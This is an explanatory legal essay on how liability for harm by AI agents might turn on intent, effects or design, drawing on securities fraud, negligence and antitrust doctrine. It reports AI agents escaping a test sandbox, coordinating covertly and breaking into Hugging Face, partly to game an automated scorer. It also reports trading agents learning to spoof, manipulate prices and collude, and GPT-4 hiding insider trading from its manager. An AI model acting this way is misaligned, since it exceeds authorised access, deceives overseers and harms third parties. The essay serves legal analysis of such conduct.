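# Should liability for harm done by AI agents depend on intent, effects or design choices?

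## What intent, effects and design choices mean in law

Liability is the legal obligation to answer for a harm, usually by paying compensation and sometimes by being punished. AI agents are AI systems that take actions, such as trading, messaging or running code, to carry out multi-step tasks with little human approval of each step. When an agent does harm, courts can apply three broad kinds of rule. An intent-based rule requires proof of a state of mind, such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness. An effects-based rule starts from the harm or the unequal result, whatever anyone intended. A design-based rule makes liability depend on whether the design, testing, release or supervision was good enough. Lawmakers and judges developed nearly all of these rules for human wrongdoers and for companies acting through human staff.

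### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the activity began on 8 July, and the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July but did not know who was responsible. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity on its own network. Its staff connected the two events the next day, and the company publicly disclosed what had happened on 21 July.

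OpenAI let two outside groups, the evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already worked out, within hours, how to produce answers to the test. Their written reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer or action, mainly suggested that they wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that it would pass answers they had not earned.

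That finding is uncertain. The investigators used AI to classify 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It identified understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications in detail and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists looking up solutions online as a primary driver. Whichever motive came first, the effort was pointless because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

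OpenAI describes the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed", and nobody has published evidence to the contrary. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But one of the agents wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," and Wijk and colleagues found that such recognition very rarely held an agent back. The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would produce something close to an indictment with a confession attached, according to Johnson (2026), *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Intent could not be inferred from the damage itself, and Hugging Face believed for five days that it was under criminal attack, according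 to Cameron's *The five-day gap*.

The victims are easier to identify, and their losses were real, though commercial. Hugging Face lost control of some internal datasets and credentials. It had to rebuild servers, replace secrets and hire forensic specialists, and it reported the matter to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI later found that its agents had run commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also misused accounts or applications belonging to customers of two other services.

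The question of what was badly designed or supervised has the longest answer. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full capability. It also did not run its software that checks written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. There were human lapses too. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, responders traced it to the same kind of evaluation, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, agent activity knocked out an internal service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, OpenAI closed the security holes it knew of, and testing resumed on 7 July.

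OpenAI can point out in reply that it had tested the isolated environment beforehand and that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. The exact instructions its researchers gave the agents are still missing from the evidence. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report left them out.

### What a claimant has to prove

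If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for the cost of the clean-up, the most ordinary claim would be negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove all four elements of negligence.

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant an obligation to take care. Courts lean here on foreseeability: whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of that kind.
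- **Breach.** The defendant did less than a reasonable person or company would have done.
- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the breach, and it is not too remote a consequence of it. OpenAI's estimate about its monitoring software matters here, because it suggests that a precaution the company already possessed would have given it time to intervene.
- **Damage.** The claimant suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates. Many American courts refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence, and it is not obvious how they would treat stolen credentials and rebuilt servers.

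Other civil claims require different elements. Fraud also requires a guilty state of mind. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm they caused without proof of fault, so the claimant does not have to prove breach.

In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show only that its version of events is more likely than not to be true. If it wins, the court can award compensation, order the defendant to stop, or in bad cases add punitive damages, which is extra money to punish malice or conscious disregard of a known risk. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can seek a fine or prison. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, carries both criminal and civil liability, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) noted after the incident, so a civil case can also require a mental element.

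AI agents cannot themselves be defendants. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) starts from the fact that AI systems act with a high degree of independence but lack legal personhood. They also own nothing, so they cannot pay damages. The possible defendants are the developer, who trains the model; the deployer, who puts it to work in a product or business; and the user, who gives it a task. OpenAI filled all three roles in the July incident, which makes that case simpler than most future ones will be. When the roles belong to different parties, each can blame the other two.

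A company can be liable for its own failings or vicariously liable for another's wrong, as an employer can be for an employee's. In September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). That argument relies heavily on the word "agents", which in law ordinarily means people who act on another's behalf. Whether software can fill that role is unsettled.

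The nonprofit also relies on a California statute, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The nonprofit must still prove the rest of its claim under a state hacking law, which applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

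### The ladder of mental states

"Knowingly" has a fairly exact meaning. The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have borrowed from, ranks four states of mind. A person acts with purpose when the result is what they want to bring about. They act with knowledge when they are practically certain that it will follow, whether or not they want it. Recklessness means being aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and going ahead anyway. At the bottom is negligence, where the person was unaware of such a risk but should have seen it. (Criminal negligence demands a worse lapse than the civil kind.)

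Each level of fault would require different proof in the July incident. Purpose would require somebody at OpenAI to have wanted a break-in. Knowledge would require somebody to have been practically certain that one would happen. For recklessness, a prosecutor would look for a person who read the June alert, understood that the agents might attack outsiders, and let the testing continue. Negligence would require only that a reasonable laboratory would have noticed the risk, even if nobody at OpenAI did. OpenAI maintains that the leaders handling the July response did not understand the significance of the message board, although another team had seen it in use in May. If so, the relevant knowledge was spread among employees, and courts disagree about whether they may combine what different employees knew and attribute it to the company.

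The more demanding mental states matter because hacking law requires them. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) observes that this law assumes a human intended the break-in. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not look to the current federal statute. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, disagreed, arguing that only the first company to suffer such an incident can plead ignorance. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) records that by early August another developer, Anthropic, had disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

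Kajunju's argument seems stronger as a case for recklessness than for knowledge. Someone who knows that agents sometimes break out is aware of a risk, but that falls short of being practically certain that these agents will break into that company. An offence that required a less culpable mental state than knowledge would avoid this difficulty. The UK's hacking statute dates from 1990, and Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, has asked whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of causing real-world cyber harm.

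### From intent to effects

The main doctrines can stand in a rough line according to how much they depend on the defendant's mind.

| Doctrine | What the claimant must prove | Where state of mind comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud | Deception or manipulation, with scienter: intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, which most US courts hold can include recklessness | Essential |
| Antitrust conspiracy | An agreement, for example between competitors to fix prices | The parties must have committed themselves to a common plan, but need not have wished anyone harm |
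| Negligence | Harm caused by failing to take reasonable care | What the defendant knew, or should have known, helps to set the standard |
| Design defect | Harm from a flaw in the plan of a whole product line that makes it unreasonably unsafe | Little; the court judges the product |
| Disparate impact | A practice with unequal results for a protected group | None at first; the defendant's reasons enter as a justification |
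| Strict liability | Harm, and that the defendant's activity or product caused it | None |

Design-based rules fall between intent-based and effects-based rules, but they have their own test. A judge decides whether what the defendant did or built was good enough, taking into account both the defendant's knowledge and the consequences.

These categories also overlap. Recklessness counts as a state of mind, but it also requires a risk that is substantial and unjustifiable. To decide whether the risk was both, a court must weigh how likely the harm was, how bad it would be and what the defendant stood to gain, much as it would in a negligence case. Disparate impact claims start from effects but can lead to arguments about design. An employer whose hiring software rejects far more women than men can defend it by showing that the software measures something the job requires, and the claimant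 can answer that a less discriminatory method would have worked as well.

A test of intent can become a test of effects in practice. *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, by the law professors Ayres and Balkin, starts from the view that present AI agents lack intentions in the human sense, so rules that depend on intention might shield their use from liability. The paper would hold the people who design, deploy and use AI to objective standards. One such standard presumes that people intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, so a court applying it would find "intent" without asking what anyone actually thought. State of mind still matters after a claimant has won on negligence, because a jury considering punitive damages will want to know whether the defendant saw the danger and carried on.

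### How a developer comes to know

Nearly every rung of the ladder, and most of the table, depends on what the defendant knew or could have found out. For AI developers, much of that knowledge comes from evaluations, which are tests, run before or after release, of what a model can do or tends to do. The July tests measured capability, and OpenAI runs them to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. After the incident, the company built an evaluation of tendency, which measures how often a model tries to compromise the surrounding infrastructure during the same exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. Such a result can be evidence for either side, since it suggests both that OpenAI's ordinary precautions work and that leaving them out was dangerous. A court may ask which tests a developer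 ran, who read the results and what they did next. California already alleges in its own civil suit that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous".

Interpretability, the other source, covers methods for using a model's internal computations to work out why it behaves as it does. A model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers. Researchers record those numbers and look for patterns that reliably accompany some idea, such as being under test or deceiving someone. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the behaviour changes, to test whether the pattern causes the behaviour or only coincides with it. These methods still give only a partial explanation, and failing to find a worrying pattern does not prove that it is absent. A model's written reasoning is easier to read but may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Wijk and colleagues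 had about 1,300 transcripts of such text and could not run the main model involved, so their account of motive rests on what the agents wrote. OpenAI has since moved that model's weights, the numbers set by training, into restricted storage, where experts could in principle still examine them.

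## Securities fraud and market manipulation as intent-based rules

American law bans securities fraud mainly through Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, issued in 1942. Section 10(b) forbids any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" that breaks SEC rules in connection with buying or selling a security. Rule 10b-5 bans schemes to defraud, false or misleading statements about material facts (those that would matter to a reasonable investor), and any practice that operates as a fraud on someone. Neither text mentions private lawsuits, but courts have allowed investors to bring them since the 1940s.

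An investor who sues for damages must prove that the defendant deceived people or manipulated the market, and did so with scienter; that the conduct was connected with a purchase or sale of securities; that the investor relied on it, directly or by trusting a price it had distorted; and that it caused a financial loss. The SEC can sue without proving reliance or loss. Insider trading falls under the same provisions because courts treat trading on important confidential information, in breach of a duty to shareholders or to the source, as deception.

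### Scienter from Hochfelder to Tellabs

The Supreme Court settled that scienter is required in a case about careless auditing. Leston Nay, the president of a small Chicago brokerage, persuaded customers to put money into escrow accounts that did not exist, and he insisted that nobody else open his mail. The fraud came to light in 1968, when Nay killed himself and left a note. His customers sued the brokerage's auditor, Ernst & Ernst, arguing that a proper audit would have exposed the mail rule and then the fraud. They accused the firm of negligence and said they were not alleging deliberate fraud.

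The investors in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) lost in the U.S. Supreme Court because they had conceded that the accounting firm they sued did not commit intentional fraud. The majority held that a damages claim under section 10(b) requires "intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". The SEC had argued that investors suffer the same harm whether the conduct is careless or deliberate. The majority answered that this reasoning would also make wholly faultless people liable, and that "manipulative" had long meant intentional conduct in the securities markets. It added that Congress had set other standards where it wanted them. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable for a misleading registration statement regardless of fault, while experts such as accountants can avoid liability by showing reasonable care. Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing that carelessness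 can hurt an investor as badly as deceit.

In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) the Court extended the scienter requirement to the SEC's own suits under section 10(b), but not to suits under two clauses of the 1933 Act that cover misconduct in the offer or sale of securities. The SEC can therefore already sue some defendants who were merely negligent.

*Hochfelder* left open whether recklessness could be enough. Most lower courts have since decided that it can, but they define it narrowly, in a way that makes it much closer to knowledge than to ordinary negligence. A common definition, quoted in the National Law Review's *Can AI Act With Scienter?* (2024), requires an extreme departure from ordinary care, with a danger of misleading investors that the defendant either knew about or that was so obvious the defendant must have known.

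Before any evidence comes out, investors must also set out detailed facts supporting a "strong inference" of scienter. Congress imposed this requirement in 1995 to try to curb abusive lawsuits. Appeals courts then disagreed about how strong the inference had to be, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act* (2007). The U.S. Supreme Court resolved the disagreement in *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights* (2007). A judge must compare the guilty explanation with the innocent ones, and the guilty explanation must be "at least as compelling as any opposing inference", so the investor's case can survive if a guilty and an innocent explanation are equally compelling.

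This comparison is awkward when the misconduct came from an AI agent. The 1995 law usually stops investors from demanding internal documents until their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss, so they must argue about someone's state of mind without seeing the agent's instructions, logs or test results. The defendant's innocent explanation will be that the software learned the behaviour by itself and nobody noticed, which will often be the more likely explanation and will sometimes be true.

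### The case for requiring intent

Intent is sometimes the only difference between a lawful trade and an unlawful one. Spoofing is placing orders to create a false impression of supply or demand. In the futures and commodities markets, federal law defines it as posting an order while intending to cancel it before anyone trades against it. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day, constantly place large orders and cancel them as prices move, so without the intent requirement the definition would cover their routine trading.

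The overlap also appears in data. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that caught all 2,400 simulated episodes of a disguised order-splitting strategy but also flagged 15% of the sessions of a large market maker programmed to trade legitimately. A rule that punished the trading pattern regardless of intent would have penalized that market maker too.

Statements raise a similar problem. An executive whose forecast of strong sales proves wrong has said something false that investors relied on. If every such mistake were fraud, companies would say as little as they could, and investors would know less. Fraud also carries heavy blame. Executives and traders can go to prison for it, and in 2020 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which polices futures markets, reached a record $920 million spoofing settlement. Punishing an accident that severely would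 be unjust, though this argument is weaker when the only consequence is a modest fine or repayment to the victims.

The intent requirement also caused few problems while people made the trading decisions, but an AI agent can spoof a market inadvertently. Byrd (2022) observes in *Learning Not to Spoof* that this seems impossible for a human trader, because nobody goes through the sequence of steps without understanding its point.

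### A trading agent that learns to spoof

Suppose a trader at a small investment firm uses an agent licensed from a software developer. The trader tells it to make as much money as possible and lets it place and cancel orders freely. After some weeks, it routinely buys shares, then posts large bids just below the market price. Other traders take the bids for real demand and raise their own. The agent then sells at the higher price and cancels its bids. Nobody told the agent to do this, and the traders who paid the inflated price have lost money.

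Byrd found almost exactly this behaviour in a simulated stock market with about a thousand other trading programs. The agent used reinforcement learning, which means it tried actions, received a numerical reward, and gradually favoured the actions that had earned more. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small penalty for each request it sent to the exchange. None of its available actions was labelled as spoofing, but it learned to combine them into spoofing because that was the most profitable combination.

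The result extends beyond one piece of software. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas worked out the conditions under which any algorithm in a broad class will learn to spoof, then compared them with Nasdaq data from April 2023. For every stock they examined, an algorithm would learn to spoof if its owner was sufficiently willing to hold unsold shares.

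If liability required purpose, all three potential defendants would probably escape it. The trader wanted profit, not to mislead anyone. The firm acts through its people, and none of them wanted to mislead anyone either. The developer sold a general tool. That would change if somebody saw the behaviour and chose it, for instance if the developer compared two versions and shipped the one whose cancelled bids earned more. The lawyer Yavar Bathaee has argued more generally that intent tests fail when nobody can trace how an AI system reached its decision. In Cartea and colleagues' model, some of the misleading orders would also have been profitable if filled, because the algorithm could resell quickly. Such orders distort the market just as much, but it is hard to say that anyone placed them intending to cancel.

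Under a knowledge test, liability depends on when someone learned what the agent was doing. Suppose that in the third week a compliance officer reads the order log, notices that the agent cancels nearly every large bid moments after selling, and tells the trader, who leaves it running. From then on the trader knows that the orders mislead people, and the firm will usually be liable for what its employee does in the course of the job. If the officer kept quiet and the trader never found out, the firm's liability could depend on whether the court would combine what different employees knew. The developer never saw the log, and if it had read Byrd's paper, that would show only that it was aware of a risk. The developer could be found to have known, however, if its own tests showed the behaviour in nearly every run.

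Most of the argument would be about recklessness. A hobbyist who gave the agent the same instruction might honestly not know that it could spoof. A professional trader would find that harder to claim in 2026, four years after Byrd's result. The firm's case would depend partly on what its competitors do. If most of them check their agents' orders automatically, trading without any check begins to look like an extreme departure from ordinary care. The case against the developer would be strongest if its tests had revealed spoofing and it sold the agent with no warning or safeguard. Even then, investors might be able to sue only the firm and the trader, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that private plaintiffs cannot use section 10(b) against those who merely assist a violation. The SEC can pursue those who assist knowingly or recklessly.

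The answer changes again if the agent trades futures. Under CFTC guidance, reckless trading is not spoofing, and Byrd therefore suggests that inadvertent spoofing by an agent may not be a violation. But the CFTC also enforces a general anti-manipulation rule, modelled on Rule 10b-5, that covers recklessness, which narrows the gap.

### Other evidence that agents reach such conduct

Researchers have seen agents discover strategies other than spoofing. Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, reports on experiments in which a trading algorithm also held a contract whose value depended on a stock's average price over the day. Told only to maximise profit, the algorithm learned to trade heavily at a loss, because moving the average made the contract worth more than the trades had cost. He and his colleagues trained two algorithms by different methods,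 and both learned to do this. The other traders in the simulated market profited from the algorithm's bad trades, so they would have had no reason to report it. The losers were outsiders whose own contracts depended on the same average.

An agent can also learn to mislead with words. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) let a reinforcement-learning trader choose how optimistic or gloomy its posts on a simulated social network should be, while a language model wrote them. The trader's reward was the change in its portfolio's value. It learned to use the posts to influence another program that traded on sentiment, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports a profit gain of about 50%. Byrd built that other program for the experiment and made it easy to mislead, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about real markets.

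In the best-known experiment with a language model, from 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the role of an investment manager at a struggling company. In the scenario, a co-worker gave it confidential news of a merger, although the company's management disapproved of insider trading. GPT-4 traded on the tip in roughly three-quarters of runs, and in about nine out of ten of those it hid the real reason when reporting to its manager, though nobody had told it to do either.

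Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the prompt supplied the role, the objective and the pressure, so GPT-4 may have just continued a story about a dishonest trader. He notes that changing the instructions substantially changed how often it traded on the tip. This is a serious objection to the claim that GPT-4 formed its own intention, but it matters much less to current securities law, because the model cannot be a defendant. The finding is still relevant to the people who can be, because it shows that ordinary commercial pressure, written into a prompt, could produce insider trading that nobody had requested. If anything, Shkolnikov's objection is a reason to look more closely at whoever wrote the prompt.

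Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, ran the same scenario on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. Teams of three agents, which divided up gathering information, planning and deciding, did so in 68.2%. In 62.2% of all team runs, the agents kept up the deception even after the manager asked about it directly. These averages are higher than a careful firm should expect, because some of the prompts urged the agents to be ruthless and the models were well behind the current best. But when the company's survival was at stake, even teams told to behave ethically kept up the deception in 80% of runs. Additional honesty training, with no examples about insider trading, reduced that to 3%.

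Newer models can behave better when the task is lawful. Nandi and colleagues gave two current Claude models ordinary trading tasks in 1,680 simulated sessions, and the only alerts came from agents accidentally trading against their own orders.

The hardest case for an intent-based rule involves no deception. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few speculators, each run by a separate learning algorithm, receive private information about an asset's value. If they all trade aggressively on it, the price quickly reflects the information and each earns little. If they all hold back, each earns more, although any one of them could temporarily do better by trading aggressively. The algorithms could not communicate and had no information about one another, yet they learned to hold back and earned more than they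 would have under competition, much as pricing algorithms can among sellers of goods.

The algorithms learned to avoid aggressive trading in two ways. Where prices were informative, a sharp price move revealed that someone had traded aggressively, and all the algorithms responded by trading aggressively for a time. This wiped out the extra profit and so worked as a punishment. Where prices were noisy, a few unlucky losses led each algorithm to treat aggressive trading as unprofitable. It then stopped trading aggressively, so the error was never corrected. Dou and colleagues call this second mechanism "artificial stupidity".

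A Rule 10b-5 claim would probably fail here before a court considered scienter, because trading cautiously on one's own information misleads nobody. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects more broadly that collusion requires an agreement and wrongdoing requires intent. He is right that "collusion" is a loaded word for this behavior, but whatever it is called, it harms other traders by making prices less competitive and less informative.

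### Whether to keep, loosen or replace scienter

The argument for leaving the law alone is that the recklessness standard can adapt. Each published experiment makes the danger more obvious, so a firm that ignores it departs further from ordinary care. Over time, this would cover the worst conduct. It would not help investors who cannot meet the pleading standard in *Tellabs*, or cover spoofing under a statute that excludes recklessness.

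In December 2023 Senator Mark Warner proposed a more drastic change, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act (FAIRR Act). It would have removed the scienter requirement for anyone who deployed an AI system that violated the securities laws, unless that person "took reasonable steps" to prevent the violation. That Congress ended without passing it. Rauterberg, whose research partly inspired the bill, describes its standard as essentially negligence, or else strict liability with a defence of reasonable caution. In an ordinary negligence case the claimant must prove that the defendant was careless, whereas under the second description the defendant must prove that it was careful. Putting the burden on the defendant is easier to justify when the defendant holds all the logs.

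In the spoofing example, the firm would be liable from the first day, whether or not anyone had read the log, unless it could show that it had taken sensible precautions. The developer might not be liable at all if licensing software to a trader did not count as deploying it.

Critics reply that such a rule would punish innocent trading. Choudhuri, in *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, warns that it could make people liable for conduct they could not foresee, and so discourage useful innovation. The exception for reasonable steps answers much of this, since nobody can reasonably be expected to prevent the unforeseeable. Offences that the law defines by their purpose are a harder problem. Without the intent element, spoofing is only placing and cancelling orders. A court would have to ask whether the agent's trading would have been manipulation had a person done it deliberately,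 or else rely on a pattern-detector of the kind that flagged Nandi's honest market maker. In both cases the judge needs a new definition of the forbidden conduct, which the bill's exception for careful firms does not provide.

Choudhuri would instead vary the liability standard with how the AI is used. A company that let an autonomous system prepare documents for an initial public offering without meaningful safeguards would face strict liability. One that used AI to help draft routine statements from verified data, under close human supervision, would be liable only on proof of scienter. This fits the existing contrast between section 11 and section 10(b), although the standard for the many uses in between would be open to dispute.

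Duties to supervise avoid some of these difficulties because they apply before anyone has lost money. EU rules already require firms to test their trading algorithms for unintended behaviour, and in the United States developers of trading algorithms must register with the industry's self-regulatory body, as Cartea and colleagues note. Fletcher and Le (2022), in *The Future of AI Accountability in the Financial Markets*, found that financial regulators had published guidance on AI but had not demanded source code or set specific standards for developers. Fletcher and Le want future rules to focus on human developers and data quality, and they warn against relying on the industry to police itself. Breaching a duty to supervise could lead to a fine or an order to fix the system without a finding of fraud.

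Byrd's experiment suggests that at least one precaution is practical. He trained a detector to estimate, from an agent's last twenty actions, the probability that it was spoofing. He then reduced the reward for a profitable trade in proportion to that probability, so at 90% the agent kept a tenth of the reward. The agent stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before. The method requires a reliable detector, but *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a model that learned to disguise spoofing as legitimate market making.

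Supervision within one firm can also miss harm that comes from how several algorithms behave together. This was the source of the harm in Dou and colleagues' market, where each speculator could have passed an audit because its own trades were unremarkable. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that none of the studies it reviewed recorded coordination between agents at different firms in a live market.

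## Antitrust conspiracy as a rule that requires agreement

Antitrust conspiracy law requires an agreement but, unlike securities fraud law, does not require deception. The trading programs that learned to restrain their trading never made an agreement.

The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890. It bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". All three words describe something that two or more parties do together, so a company that raises its prices alone does not break section 1. Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal per se, or automatically, and the defendants cannot defend it by arguing that the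 prices were fair. Customers who overpaid can recover three times their loss, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years.

### Why matching a rival's price is lawful

Suppose two petrol stations stand on opposite sides of a road. Their owners have never spoken, but each can see the other's prices. If one station cuts its price, the other will follow and both will earn less on every litre, so both keep their prices high. Economists call this tacit collusion, and lawyers call it conscious parallelism. American courts treat this conduct as lawful, even though drivers may pay as much as they would to a cartel.

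Whether the high price lasts depends on how much the owners value future profit. Suppose the two stations together earn M a day at the monopoly price and split it equally. A station that undercuts takes nearly all of M for one day, and the price war that follows leaves both with nothing. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be what a dollar of tomorrow's profit is worth to the owner today. Keeping the price high is worth (M/2)/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth M, so undercutting isn't profitable when δ is at least 1/2. With n stations the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten stations. Tacit collusion is therefore mainly a problem in markets with few sellers. Pricing software makes it easier, because a rival that responds in minutes leaves almost no time to profit from a price cut.

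Some scholars have wanted to ban rivals from matching each other's prices even without an agreement. Richard Posner, later a judge, argued that raising a price can be an offer and matching it an acceptance. Donald Turner, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division in the 1960s, pointed out that a court would have no sensible remedy to order. It cannot tell a petrol station to ignore a rival's prices, and judges are badly placed to set the price of petrol. Identical prices are also poor evidence of an agreement, since both stations pay more when the price of oil rises.

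Courts have largely followed Turner, so a claimant without direct proof of an agreement needs "plus factors", meaning evidence beyond parallel prices. The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a federal appeal ruling on hotel prices, lists a motive to conspire, conduct against the defendant's own interests, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. Motive proves little in a market with few sellers, because every seller would like prices to stay high.

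### Where intent comes in

A gas station owner who keeps the price high, hoping the station across the street will do the same, intends to avoid competition but breaks no law. If the two owners agree on a price, they break the law even if they sincerely believe they are saving local jobs. Once the claimant in a civil price-fixing case has proved the agreement, the court does not inquire into anyone's purposes, as the Ninth Circuit confirmed in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025).

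The claimant must prove a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". This is still partly a matter of mental state, because each party must know of the plan and join it. But unlike scienter in securities fraud, which concerns one defendant's readiness to mislead, an agreement is a relation between wrongdoers, who may never think about the customer.

Criminal cases also require intent, as the Supreme Court established in 1978. In a price-fixing prosecution, this usually means proving that the defendant knowingly joined the agreement. In a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, who leads the Justice Department's criminal antitrust work, described the offence as one of "general intent". Prosecutors must prove that the conduct was deliberate but not that the defendant knew it was a crime, and a lawyer's prior approval is no defence.

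### Cartels that run through software

The easiest cases involve people who make a deal and use software to carry it out. David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty in 2015 to fixing prices with rival sellers. He had written code that set prices in line with their agreement. Using code did not change the offence, and neither would using an AI agent if two sales managers agreed on a price and told the agent to hold it.

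Cases are much harder when competitors never speak to each other but buy pricing advice from the same supplier. Lawyers picture a wheel, with the supplier as the hub and its dealings with each competitor as the spokes. To prove price-fixing, the claimant must also show a rim, which is an agreement, possibly tacit, among the competitors themselves. In 1939 the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy against eight film distributors after a cinema chain sent them all the same letter, which named every addressee and asked for restrictions on rival cinemas. Nobody proved that the distributors had talked to each other, but each knew that the others had received the invitation and that the plan would work only if all of them took part.

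The Justice Department made a similar argument about pricing algorithms in *Gibson*. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the department told the court that a software seller's pitch could be an invitation, for example if the seller let hotels know that their competitors had heard the same pitch and that the product would help them avoid competing. Hotels that then used the product would have accepted the invitation. The department added that competitors can act together by adopting common starting prices, even if their final prices differ.

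### One software company, two appeal rulings

Cendyn sells software that recommends hotel room prices. Guests sued Cendyn and several casino hotels, first in Las Vegas and then in Atlantic City. Caesars was a defendant in both cases. Both trial judges dismissed the claims before any evidence came out, but the results differed on appeal.

The Las Vegas hotels began using the software at various times from 2004 onwards. Each supplied its own confidential price and booking data, and the software returned recommendations at least daily. A hotel could put it on "autopilot", which uploaded the new prices automatically. Cendyn advertised that clients accepted its recommendations 90% of the time. But the guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another.

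By the time the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2025, the guests had also abandoned their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves. They argued only that the separate licences, taken together, had raised prices. The court upheld the dismissal and compared the software to a market research firm that tells several hotels their guests like to sleep late. All of them may start charging for a later check-out, but each still wants to win customers from the others. The court considered the licences ordinary contracts for advice, and in its view higher prices afterwards did not make them restraints of trade.

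Herbert Hovenkamp, co-author of an antitrust treatise that the court cited, wrote in 2026 that the court's approach "seems quite wrong", because the hotels usually followed the recommendations and could automate them. That criticism applies mostly to the claim the guests had dropped. The court's comparison of Cendyn's product to research about guests' sleeping habits is a better target, because such research contains no information about what the hotel next door will charge, while the product took competitors' published prices into account.

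The Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case in July 2026. It read the complaint as alleging that Cendyn combined the hotels' confidential data and used it to advise each of them, and that every hotel knew this. Staff needed special permission to override a recommendation, and Cendyn allegedly scored hotels on how often they overrode one. A former Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". In 2022 the hotels allegedly rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Casino hotels have a special reason to fill rooms, because guests gamble, and the judges could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for keeping prices up.

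For this ruling, the guests only had to make an agreement plausible, an easier standard than the "strong inference" that an investor needs for scienter. The court did not find that anyone had fixed prices, and the guests must still prove an agreement.

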